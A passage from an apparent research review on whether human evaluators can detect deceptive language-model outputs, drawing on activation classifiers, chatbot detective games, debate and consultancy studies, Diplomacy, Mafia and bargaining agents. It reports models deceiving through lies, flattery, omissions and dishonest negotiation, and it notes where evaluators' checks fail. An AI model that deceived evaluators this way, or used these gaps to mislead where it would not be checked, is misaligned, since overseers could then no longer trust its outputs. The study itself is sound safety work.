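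Many evaluators cannot read the reasoning. As of September 2026, OpenAI's developer interface gave the number of reasoning tokens but not the text, according to Morales and colleagues. The number of tokens is weak evidence, since a long chain of thought may only mean that the question was hard.

People with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, can look for signs of deception there. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. They distinguished honest answers from uninstructed deceptive ones with 93% accuracy. Classifiers trained on instructed lies reached at most 89% on the uninstructed ones. Luikham studied only one model and used another, GPT-4.1 Mini, to judge which uninstructed answers were deceptive. Users of commercial chatbots can't use this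 method because they have no access to the activations.

### What a judge of a model lacks

Someone judging a model's output can also have a disadvantage that laboratory judges do not, because the model may have been trained on far more material about the subject than the judge has read. People's suspicions depend heavily on whether a statement is plausible, and a reader who doesn't know chemistry can't tell whether a claim about a reaction is plausible. Asking the model to explain would only produce more claims the reader can't assess.

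Another limitation is that a laboratory judge typically assesses 16 statements, while an evaluator may read hundreds of outputs. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that fatigue from sustained exposure reduced people's detection of fake news by 10.2 percentage points. An evaluator whose hit rate fell by that much from the laboratory rate of 0.47 would catch about 7 of 20 deceptive outputs instead of 9.

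People usually also have a reputation to protect. The risk of losing others' trust if caught lying gives a colleague a reason to be honest, and gives others a reason to believe them. A model does not face this risk, although its developer may. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information, yet came to trust it more when they saw advantages in using it. An organisation can partly make up for the missing incentive by checking many outputs from the same model and recording how often they mislead.

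The argument therefore holds for evaluators who see only the answer, but not for those who also have the documents, the logs and enough time to use them.

### Four hard cases about intent

The argument concerns lies, but much of what misleads an evaluator may involve no attempt to deceive. Four common cases are hard to classify.

A language model may invent a citation without any belief about whether the article exists. In a 2023 essay in The Scholarly Kitchen, the writer asked ChatGPT about a study it had made up, and concluded that its apology had turned bullshit into a lie. But an apology is poor evidence of lying, because models sometimes apologise for correct answers. Asking in new conversations whether the article exists is a better test, because consistent denials would suggest that the citation was a lie, and varying answers would suggest indifference to truth.

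Identifying flattery as deception requires the same kind of comparison. Suppose a model calls a user's business plan excellent, but calls the same plan weak when a stranger seems to have written it. The praise contradicts the model's other assessment, so it counts as deception in the limited sense used for models, even if training only rewarded answers that users liked. Users can also push a model into inventing facts. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes research in which GPT invented a film scene after a user nudged it.

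Whether a role-played character deceives anyone depends on what the listener knows. A user who asks for a conversation with a flat-earther is not deceived when the character denies that the Earth is round. If a company secretly instructs its chatbot to play a satisfied customer, the chatbot's statements may well deceive users. In that case the company intends the deception, whether or not the model does.

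A selective summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. If a model summarises a drug trial by describing the benefits and leaving out the side effects, an evaluator who checks each sentence will find no errors. Among the measures Abdulhai and colleagues tested, a count of false statements would also give the summary a perfect score, but a measure of the listener's beliefs could detect the harm. The belief measure agreed better with people's judgments of what was deceptive.

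Omissions may also be more common than outright falsehoods. Luikham gave Llama reasons to mislead without telling it to, and had GPT-4.1 Mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for deception. Scores averaged 49.7 in scenarios that invited omission and 6.2 in those that invited fabrication. The first figure may be too high, because GPT-4.1 Mini sometimes penalised an answer for leaving out details that the user didn't need.

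### Findings that apply without intent

The findings about judges don't depend on what the sender intends. An evaluator who leans towards "true" will accept an honest error as readily as a lie. If misleading outputs are rare, most of the evaluator's flags will be wrong in both cases. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most evaluators share. Checking whether a cited article exists also works for both errors and lies.

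Most findings about cues depend on the sender's intent to deceive. The verifiability approach relies on liars avoiding details that someone could check, and withholding evidence from a suspect works because a guilty suspect tries to hide something. A sender who believes a false statement has no reason to do either. If all of a model's false statements were honest errors, these methods would not help an evaluator, and the model's manner would be the same whether it was right or wrong.

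### Whether intent matters to an evaluator

One view is that an evaluator can ignore intent. A wrong dose harms a patient equally whether the answer recommending it was a lie or a mistake, so the evaluator should reject the answer either way. Intent is also hard to establish in a model. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring recommendations, and an evaluator could similarly record whether an answer would leave a reader with a false belief.

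On the other view, intent matters because it affects where false statements occur. Suppose an organisation can check only half of a model's outputs, those on familiar subjects, and finds that 2% of them are false. If the errors are honest and the unfamiliar subjects are no harder for the model, the rate among the unchecked outputs should be about the same. A model that misleads where it is least likely to be caught could have a much higher rate there, and the checks would not reveal it. Intent also affects the remedy, because better sources may correct an honest error, but a model that already had the right information needs different training or instructions.

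*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also treats lying as a separate problem from hallucination, the usual term for a model's unintended inventions. It scores answers from 1 for the truth to 10 for the most convincing lie, on the grounds that a persuasive lie is more dangerous than an obvious one. The same is true of unintended inventions, so this reason doesn't show that intent matters.

An evaluator who finds a false statement can reject it without knowing its cause, so the first view is right about a single output. But the second view is right about how to check a model. An organisation that cannot rule out deception should not assume that the outputs it can check are typical of the rest, and should pay for some expensive checks on subjects where the model would be least able to predict them.

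## Experiments in which people judge deceptive AI text

A few experiments have directly tested how well people judge deceptive text from language models. In some, participants had to identify which of two chatbots was deceiving them, and in others they had to decide whether to believe what a model told them. In almost all of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to mislead, so the results may not apply to models that mislead without being told to.

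### The RogueAI game

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. The player first read about a case, such as an insulting email sent to the organisers from the festival's own account. The two suspects were chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was told to tell the truth, and the other was told that it had committed the offence and could lie about it. The player could ask each chatbot up to four questions and then had to choose which chatbot to shut off.

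A program assigned the roles at random, and neither chatbot could see the other's conversation. Both were instructed to get the player to shut off the other one. The guilty chatbot didn't have to lie, so it could answer most questions honestly and lie only when it mattered. In a case about stolen bank passwords, even the innocent one was instructed to mention an embarrassing system failure only if the player asked about the time when it happened.

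Players identified the deceiver in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so they did slightly better than guessing. Comparing this with the laboratory results takes one more step, because choosing between two senders is easier than judging one alone. For a judge with no preference for either position,

share correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

A share of 56.6% gives a d′ of about 0.24, which matches the mean in the 2006 meta-analysis. This does not establish that the two groups were equally skilled, because players judged each chatbot on several answers, while laboratory judges usually assess one statement. Even with the additional material, the players did not do noticeably better.

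Accuracy was 59.9% in the email case, 55.4% in the bank case and 46.7% in a third case, where the guilty chatbot was a villain posing as a superhero. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a false identity is harder to expose than a false alibi, but this is a guess, since the differences between the cases were not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

### What the players asked

Players who asked more questions were not consistently more accurate. Those who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the overall average. But players chose when to stop, so those who asked the most may have found the case hardest.

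Candussio and colleagues also compared games in which players used certain kinds of question with games in which they did not.

| What the player did | Share of games | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused a chatbot directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asked about a specific fact of the case | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asked what the other chatbot would say | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

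The paper gives no significance test for accusations. A standard test of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, one explanation is that players who accuse a chatbot have already made up their minds, and the accusation lets it make a convincing denial. Players may also have made accusations when their other questions hadn't helped, in which case the accusations did no harm.

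The federal agents in Levine and colleagues' experiment got most cheaters to admit what they had done. The players had little chance of getting a confession, because the guilty chatbot had instructions to keep its role secret and avoid being shut off. The players also had no evidence of their own, so one who asked about access logs could not check the answer.

In about two thirds of the games, players asked both chatbots much the same questions, which made the answers easier to compare. Players who were right did this only slightly more often than players who were wrong, and the difference was not significant.

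### The deceptive chatbot's style

The two chatbots wrote differently, as these averages per answer show.

| | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with a hedge, such as "perhaps" or "I think" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Candussio and colleagues fitted a statistical equation to the differences in length, hedging, question marks and ellipses between the two chatbots in each game. It identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.98. Choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words was right 60.8% of the time. Both methods were more accurate than the players. The best single predictor was how often a chatbot answered with a question.

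This resembles the earlier finding that equations do better than people at telling human lies from truths, and the same doubts apply. The researchers tested the equation on games it had not been fitted to, but those games used the same model, instructions and three cases.

The strongest cue, replying with a question, may even have come from the instructions. The guilty chatbot was instructed to "divert" when the player asked about the key moment, and asking a question back is an obvious way to do that. The equation may therefore have been fitted to detect a chatbot following this particular instruction. A better test would apply the existing equation, without refitting it, to a chatbot instructed only to avoid blame.

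Uncertainty and a lack of detail are the two strongest cues to human lying, and uncertainty appeared much more clearly here. The deceptive chatbot hedged nearly twice as often as the truthful one, but its answers were only about 6% shorter.

Even a real difference in hedging would be of little use to an evaluator who reads 1,000 outputs, 20 of them deceptive. If hedges were as common as in the game and the evaluator flagged every output containing one, they would catch about 6 deceptive outputs and wrongly flag about 163 honest ones. Many of the hedges in those honest outputs would reflect justified uncertainty, and flagging them would penalise the model for expressing it.

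The players were festival visitors who chose to play. Nobody recorded how familiar they were with chatbots, and the figures are for games rather than people, so someone who played twice counts twice. All the games were in Italian and used one model. The study is good evidence that untrained people can question a deceptive chatbot and learn little, but the exact percentages could easily change with another model or set of instructions.

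### Who wrote a text and whether it is true

Studies of AI-written news often ask whether a person or a machine wrote the text and whether its content is true, two questions that are easy to confuse. In *Interrupting the Chain*, 504 participants answered both questions about short news items, giving 2,438 judgments in total. People wrote some of the items, and seven language models wrote the rest. The table shows the results for the AI-written items.

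| AI-written items | Recognised as AI-written | Correctly judged true or false |
|---|---|---|
| False news | 58.6% | 75.1% |
| True news | 44.6% | 65.8% |

Participants were much better at judging whether a story was true than whether a person or a machine wrote it. They recognised true AI-written news as machine-written less than half the time. They may have judged origin partly by whether the story seemed odd, which would explain why they attributed false stories to a machine more often.

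Knowing a subject helps readers judge whether a text is true, but not whether a person or a model wrote it. A reader who knows that a minister resigned in March can reject a story in which the minister signs a law in May, however well written it is. The mistake doesn't show who wrote the story, since people and models can both make it.

This explanation of the difference is not a finding of the study. Participants rated how familiar they were with each topic, but the paper does not report whether those who were more familiar with a topic were more accurate. Some of the false stories may also have been implausible enough for anyone to reject. People who said they were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more suspicious (a correlation of 0.20), but hardly more accurate.

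Participants who took more than 34 seconds over an item judged its truth correctly 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those who answered faster. Slower answers about origin were also more accurate, at 56.4% compared with 47.8%. The researchers did not assign people to answer quickly or slowly, so careful participants may have been better judges anyway. Fatigue reduced accuracy on fake news but not on origin, where accuracy stayed at about 56%. Fatigue may do more harm when a judge has to recall facts and compare them with the text.

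People have also had limited success at telling human conversations from AI-generated ones. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly identified human discussions 61% of the time when the alternatives came from GPT-4o or Llama 3. Low scores at identifying who wrote a text do not show that an evaluator will miss false statements in it. The higher scores for judging truth are more relevant, but they come from tests of text by models that were already several generations old in 2026, the most recent being GPT-4o.

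### Deceptive verdicts with explanations

A reader who doesn't know a subject might ask a model whether a claim is true and why. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the model's verdict is wrong. The study used GPT-3, which was already old when the paper was published.

The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), giving 23,840 ratings in the main analysis. After each rating they saw a verdict from an AI system and could change their answer. Half the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason. Participants learned only at the end that some of the verdicts were deceptive.

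The table gives the estimated effects of deceptive feedback on belief in headlines, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | +1.03 | −2.44 |

An explanation therefore made a deceptive verdict about 40% to 45% more effective. The system also increased people's doubt in true headlines more than their belief in false ones. This matters for organisations that use one model to check another's claims, because the checker could mislead evaluators by criticising correct answers as well as by approving wrong ones.

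Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. If people's first ratings were already mostly on the right side, honest explanations had less to change, so the difference does not necessarily mean that lies make better arguments. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, either.

Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more than others did when they saw a deceptive explanation. This does not contradict the point about knowing a subject, because people rated their own knowledge and many may have overrated it. Scores on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers made no significant difference.

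People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. For a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand, one explanation was that Newsmax had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand. An evaluator can notice such a gap without knowing the subject, but a better model would presumably leave fewer of them.

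The researchers chose the most suitable of several explanations for each headline and checked them by hand, so these were better than GPT-3's usual output. Their labels were not always right, however. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true trivia statement and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This item doesn't affect the headline results above, but it shows how a wrong label can cause a correct judgment to be counted as a mistake.

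The experiment measured belief and did not ask anyone to detect deception, so it gives no hit rate. The same is true of an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025). They paired quiz-takers with a person or a language model who tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer. Misleading advice from the model lowered the quiz-takers' scores, and they followed the model more often than they followed people who earned money for persuading them. Some quiz-takers may have doubted the advice and followed it anyway.

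### Advisers assigned the wrong answer

Consultancy experiments come closer to an evaluator's position. A judge chooses between two answers to a question with help from one adviser, the consultant. The researchers assign the consultant either the right or the wrong answer, and it argues for that answer regardless of which one it would otherwise give. The judge knows that the consultant may be arguing for the wrong answer and can usually question it.

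*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The consultant, GPT-4-Turbo, had the story, but the judge did not. The consultant could quote from it, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. To make the consultant more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and had a model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. They also ran debates, in which two copies of the model argued for opposite answers.

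The researchers trained and selected 21 judges from a group of 30 people. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges with a consultant were right 78% of the time, and judges who read a debate were right 88% of the time. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the 78% is the average of judges' accuracy when the consultant was honest and when it was not. Even if judges were always right when the consultant was honest, they must have rejected the wrong answer at least 56% of the time when the consultant argued for it.

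Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all the wrong judgments. In 74% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The judge went along with the consultant without plausible evidence in only 14%. The consultant could quote passages that seemed to support its answer and leave out those that contradicted it. When no contrary passage appeared, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding one or none existed. Judges did not do significantly better when they asked the questions themselves than when a model did.

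This problem differs from truth bias, and warning judges to be more suspicious would not solve it. The judges needed access to the story, or an opponent who had read it. In debates, the opponent could supply the missing passage, and most remaining mistakes occurred because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier study, found the opposite pattern for dishonest advisers. Judges with an AI consultant were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. The AI consultants probably defended false answers so badly that judges could tell which side they were on.

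That advantage probably depended more on the model's weakness than on the judges' skill. When Khan and colleagues used models as judges, selecting more persuasive arguments helped consultants most when they were defending wrong answers, and the judges' accuracy fell. An organisation's evaluators may therefore catch one model's falsehoods easily but do worse with its successor's.

### A newer consultant without a source to quote

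Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, and questions about science and technology. One question was whether the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale computer (a billion billion calculations per second) in 2022, or the first petascale one (a thousand times slower). The judges were online participants without expert knowledge who were told not to look anything up. Each judged one case.

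Before talking to the consultant, 51.25% of the judges chose the right answer, compared with 48.75% afterwards. The conversation made them more confident but no more accurate. The study split 507 participants across five conditions, or about 100 in each on average, so the margin of error on each percentage is roughly 10 points either way. Consultancy may have helped or harmed slightly, but a gain as large as the one Khan and colleagues found is unlikely.

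Several things could explain why these judges did so much worse than those in the 2024 study. Claude Opus 4.5 may be more persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and Khan and colleagues had trained and selected their judges. The later judges also had only the consultant's word, while those in the 2024 study could rely on quotations that a program had checked, and most of those who answered a survey said they mainly did so. Khan and colleagues had warned that without checked quotations, an adviser could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was correct.

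Debate seemed to help even without such evidence. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. However, the starting accuracy was unusually low, and guessing alone would have raised it to 50%. The final difference between the debate and consultancy groups was about 9 points, which is too small to be reliable with groups of this size. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements and did not have experts check them.

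*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also supports debate. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either a consultant with a 50% chance of being right or two opposing debaters. They judged more accurately after a debate, while consultancy tended to make them more confident whether or not they were correct.

### Confidence and votes

In ordinary lie detection, a judge's confidence barely predicts accuracy. It was a better predictor after AI debates. When Khan and colleagues included only judgments made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. In Carro and colleagues' data, judgments after a debate were 61.3% accurate overall and 74.0% accurate when confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Judges who have read both sides have probably seen when one argument answers the other, and their confidence can reflect that.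 A judge who has heard only one side may be confident just because the consultant was persuasive.

Combining people's judgments also helped in some cases. Khan and colleagues found that weighting votes by confidence raised human accuracy by up to 10 points in both consultancies and debates. Carro and colleagues combined people's judgments after debates in the same way, and the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. Klein and Epley's groups did gain from discussion, but people who have all read the same debate may have little new to tell one another.

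### Comparing the results

The table lists the experiments that tested similar questions. "Share deceptive" is the share of cases in which the sender was deceptive or argued for the wrong answer.

| Study | Judge's task | Model | Share deceptive | Information available to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candussio and colleagues | Pick the deceiver from two chatbots | GPT-4.1 | Exactly one of two | Up to eight answers | 56.6% |
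| *Interrupting the Chain* | Decide whether AI-written news is true | Seven models, up to GPT-4o | Separate results for true and false news | The text and general knowledge | 75.1% on false news, 65.8% on true news |
| Danry and colleagues | Rate belief in a headline | GPT-3 | Half | A verdict, sometimes with a reason | Not comparable, as the study measured changes in belief |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Choose between two answers | A model from 2023 | About half | The consultant's arguments, but not the story | 80% |
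| Khan and colleagues | Choose between two answers | GPT-4-Turbo | Half | The consultant's arguments and checked quotations | 78%, or 60% without help |
| Carro and colleagues | Choose between two answers | Claude Opus 4.5 | Half | The consultant's arguments and general knowledge | 49%, or 51% before the advice |

An average of these percentages would have no clear meaning, partly because the same percentage can reflect different abilities. A score of 56.6% implies a d′ of 0.24 when the judge chooses between two senders, but 0.33 when a neutral judge assesses senders one at a time. In the consultancies, the percentage is the share of judges' answers that were correct, including those they would have got right without advice.

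Accuracy also depends on the share of cases that are deceptive. Readers with the scores reported in *Interrupting the Chain* would be right about 70% of the time if half the stories were false, but only 66% if 2% were false. None of the experiments made deception as rare as it may be in a model's everyday output, and in most, the judges knew or could guess that someone might be misleading them.

The largest differences in the table probably come from what the judges could check. The best starting point for predicting how an organisation's evaluators will do is therefore the experiment whose judges had the most similar information. If the evaluators see checked quotations from a source, 78% accuracy is a reasonable first estimate. If they have only the model's account of an unfamiliar subject, the results of the festival game and of Carro and colleagues' consultancies suggest that they will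 do little better than chance.

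## Deceptive players in games and negotiation

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told the sender to lie. People who play Diplomacy or Mafia choose when to lie, and they do it because it helps them win. The rules also assign each player a role and the game records every move, so researchers can compare what players say with who they are and what they do. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden role gives players a reason to deceive, and that closed rules make each deception observable. In some studies, players also label their own lies, which shows intent that their moves alone may not reveal.

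In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. Every turn they negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously, so no promise is binding. Players need allies to gain territory, but each wants to win alone, so alliances tend to end in betrayal.

In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and know who their partners are. Each night they eliminate one of the ordinary players, and each day the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players, and the others win by voting out every mafia member.

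### Players who label their own lies

In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues collected twelve games of Diplomacy in which senders recorded whether each message was a lie as they sent it, and recipients recorded whether it seemed to be one as they received it. In one exchange, Russia told Turkey about a planned move and asked for support. Turkey agreed and meant it, but Russia had labelled its own message a lie.

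In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) count 842 lies among the 17,289 messages in these games, or 4.9%. Even in a game that rewards betrayal, players lied far less often than senders do in a typical laboratory experiment. The researchers sorted the lies by keyword and found 286 about moves, such as a promise to support an attack. In other lies, players feigned loyalty, gave false excuses or withheld information. Someone who only compared messages with moves could miss many of these.

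### Suspicion of Cicero

Cicero, an AI system that Meta introduced in 2022, chose its moves with a strategic planner and used a language model to write messages that reflected them. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games with 69 people, who knew that an AI was taking part. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The people labelled their messages much as Peskov's players had. They also guessed which opponents were AI and were usually right by the end of a game.

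| Sender of messages to people | Messages | Recipient thought it was a lie | Sender broke a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| Another person | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.5% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected one another, although it broke commitments half as often. They suspected 1,005 of its messages, but the researchers' program marked only 53 of all Cicero's messages as containing a broken commitment. People therefore seem to have often suspected the wrong sender.

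The program translated each message into moves and checked whether the sender's final orders included them. Only 51% of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It could not recognise a false promise of alliance, and it counted a change of plan as a broken commitment even if the sender had not meant to deceive. The comparison between Cicero and people still holds if these errors were equally common for both, but they may not have been, because Cicero wrote in a more transactional style. Nobody labelled Cicero's messages as lies or truths.

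The players may have been reacting to the sender as much as to the content of the messages. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which gave them another reason to be wary. They adopted 10.9% of the moves Cicero tried to persuade them to make, compared with 21.1% when other people did the persuading. An evaluator could make the same mistake by distrusting an output because a machine wrote it rather than because of its content.

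People also lied to Cicero more than to one another. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5.3%) as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge.

### How many human lies the players caught

In the labeled messages between people, recipients identified 5 of the 45 lies and wrongly suspected 157 of the 2,231 other messages. If they had suspected the same number of messages at random, they would have caught about three lies. The hit rate of 11% and false-alarm rate of 7% give a d′ of about 0.25, almost the same as the mean of 0.24 in the 2006 meta-analysis, but 45 lies are too few for a precise estimate.

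The players were much less ready to say "lie" than laboratory judges, with a criterion of about 1.35 compared with 0.18 in the meta-analysis. A high threshold makes sense when lies are rare, but the players may also have been too busy to question most messages, since each turn allowed only ten minutes for negotiation. They judged 91% of the messages correctly but missed 40 of the 45 lies.

### Offers that are too good to be true

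A Diplomacy player can also ask what the other side would gain by lying. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector that applies this test to proposals, using Cicero's estimates of how well each player is likely to do after a given combination of moves.

Suppose Austria proposes a joint attack to Italy. Italy can accept or decline, and Austria can keep its promise or betray Italy. The detector calculates three quantities using u, a player's estimated prospects.

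bait = u(Italy; accept, keep) − u(Italy; decline, keep)

switch = u(Italy; accept, keep) − u(Italy; accept, betray)

edge = u(Austria; accept, betray) − u(Austria; decline, betray)

The bait is what Italy would gain by accepting an honest offer from Austria, the switch is how much worse off than promised Italy would be if the offer were false, and the edge is what Austria would gain by betraying Italy. If Italy's prospects are 7 when it declines, 10 when both cooperate and 3 when Austria betrays it, the bait is 3 (10 − 7) and the switch is 7 (10 − 3). A classifier then combines the three quantities with the wording of the message.

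Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 of the messages that Peskov's players had labelled, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. They also gave Llama 3.1, a general language model, each message along with the board position and the moves that Cicero predicted. Llama flagged 44 of the lies but also 412 honest messages. The table applies these rates, and those of the people in the Cicero games, to 1,000 messages with 20 lies.

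| Judge | Lies caught, out of 20 | Honest messages flagged, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Average laboratory judge | 9 | 382 |
| Diplomacy players judging other people | 2 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | 439 |
| Incentive-based detector | 5 | 1 |

Llama's d′ was only about 0.26, so having the relevant facts did not help it much. The incentive-based detector misses most lies, but its flags are usually worth investigating. Its one false alarm was a message from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word.

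The detector's false alarm rate is probably higher on new games than its single false alarm suggests, because the training and test messages came from the same twelve games. On a larger collection of games between people and Cicero, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the detector's flags. The detector also needs an explicit proposal to analyse, and 41 of the 61 lies it missed in the first test contained none it could use. Wongkamjan and colleagues have not yet tested whether the detector's warnings help people during a game.

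People who evaluate AI outputs seldom have anything like Cicero's estimates. The rules of Diplomacy set each player's goal, but a language model's reasons for giving a misleading answer may be unknown. The approach suits negotiations better because each side's interests are easier to work out.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had language models bargain with one another when one side knew more than the other. Training a model to maximise its own gain made it a stronger but less honest bargainer, whichever side it was on. Its language stayed bland, but its offers were bad enough that the other side should have walked away. The messages would have given a reader few signs of lying, but anyone who knew what the goods were worth could have rejected the offers.

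Other false claims in negotiations are easier to check. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, most of all OpenAI's o4-mini, falsely claimed to have alternatives to fall back on if the talks failed. If a buyer claims to have a cheaper offer elsewhere, the seller can ask to see it.

### Language models in the mafia

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared how well language models and people hide that they are mafia in the game Mafia. It used 35 ten-player games played entirely by GPT-4o, with two mafia members in each, and 28 games between people from an earlier dataset. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript with the roles removed and named two suspects. Both models were already old when the paper appeared.

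| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same result expected from guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both mafia members | 8.1% | 12.6% |

Kao and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that language models deceive better than people in this setting. Guessing was slightly easier in the human games, which had fewer players on average, and allowing for this reduces the gap in the first row from about 6 points to 4. The averages also count most games several times, because the detector read each one up to the end of the first day, then the second, and so on. Even if all 198 of these transcripts were independent, a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. Among the few games that lasted four days, the detector did better on GPT-4o's games (78%) than on the human ones (62.5%).

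The GPT-4o transcripts were also much longer than the human ones. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged 6, and the GPT-4o games had almost four times as many messages, so each contained nearly 70 times as much text. Kao and colleagues argue that the extra text did not overwhelm the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days. But later days also add votes and eliminations, which could raise its accuracy even if the longer messages made the task harder.

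The results are also hard to compare because people and GPT-4o played in separate games. GPT-4o's mafia members had to blend in with ordinary players who were also GPT-4o and wrote in the same style, but they might have stood out among people. The human mafia members played with other people, whose short messages may have given the detector different cues.

The judge was also a machine, so the result doesn't show whether people would find GPT-4o harder to catch. A person might lose patience with thousands of words of discussion, or notice a contradiction that GPT-4-Turbo missed. To compare people and models fairly, researchers would have to put them in the same games, limit the length of their messages, and ask human players whom they suspected.

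Newer work has better detectors but still relies on machine judges. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (*AVCORP*, 2026) trained a small model to find the deceivers in Avalon, a game in which a few Evil players secretly sabotage the group's quests. The model matched Claude Opus 5.5 and outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 games that language models had helped to generate. Training also improved the model on 20 games between people, but this is not evidence of how well people would do.

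What a model does in a game can matter more than what it says. Ahn and colleagues had models play a three-dimensional version of Among Us, in which impostors try to kill their crewmates without being noticed. Winning models differed most clearly from losing ones in acting like ordinary crewmates, for example by pretending to carry out a task. Someone who read only the discussions would have missed this, and evaluators face a similar problem if they read an AI agent's report but not its action log.

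### People and models in the same game

The festival game *RogueAI* is the closest of these games to an evaluator's task, and its players did little better than guessing. Other games that mix people and language models test something slightly different.

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) had an AI try to detect deceptive humans in the game Avalon. The AI always played on the Good side and had to identify the Evil players. It won 67% of its games against novice human players. A statistical model estimated who was Evil from the teams, votes and quest results, and a language model adjusted the estimates after reading the discussion.

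Moves can reveal a player's role regardless of what anyone says. Suppose two of five players are Evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and Carol and Dave go on another, which also fails. Each pair must contain one Evil player, so Eve is Good. Background facts gave judges in the laboratory the same advantage, and an AI player that tracks the moves can use it without being good at reading people.

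Kao and colleagues also mention Werewolf games in which Xu and colleagues mixed people with language models and compared how often each won. Winning depends on strategy and persuasion as well as deception, so win rates don't measure how often people spotted a lie. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied games of Among Us played only by AI agents. It recommends testing groups of people and models next, to measure both how well models deceive people and how well models detect deception.

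*Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which an AI impersonates a writer to his friends, in some rounds against the writer himself. The researchers tell the friends only afterwards that one of the players is an AI. The friends can ask about shared experiences and recognise a wrong answer, so the game should show how well people detect an impersonator of someone they know.

### When everyone expects deception

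People who play Diplomacy or Mafia have agreed to a game where others may lie to them. In Mafia, they usually also know how many deceivers there are, so their task is to identify them. Someone evaluating an AI's outputs has to decide whether there is any deception at all, and may never think to ask. Games are therefore poor evidence of how often people would become suspicious of a model that is supposed to be helping them.

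Games are poor evidence of how often models deceive people in other settings. A model that lies when it plays a mafia member in the game Mafia is following the rules, and it may be honest when a user asks for medical advice. A model that bluffs badly in a game could still mislead people about subjects they don't understand.

Bargaining is closer to ordinary use than games are. A company could train an agent to get good prices without telling it to lie, and *Used Car Salesbots?* suggests that such training can still make an agent less honest. Customers dealing with the agent would not have agreed to a game in which lying is allowed.

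## Machine lie detectors as aids to human judges
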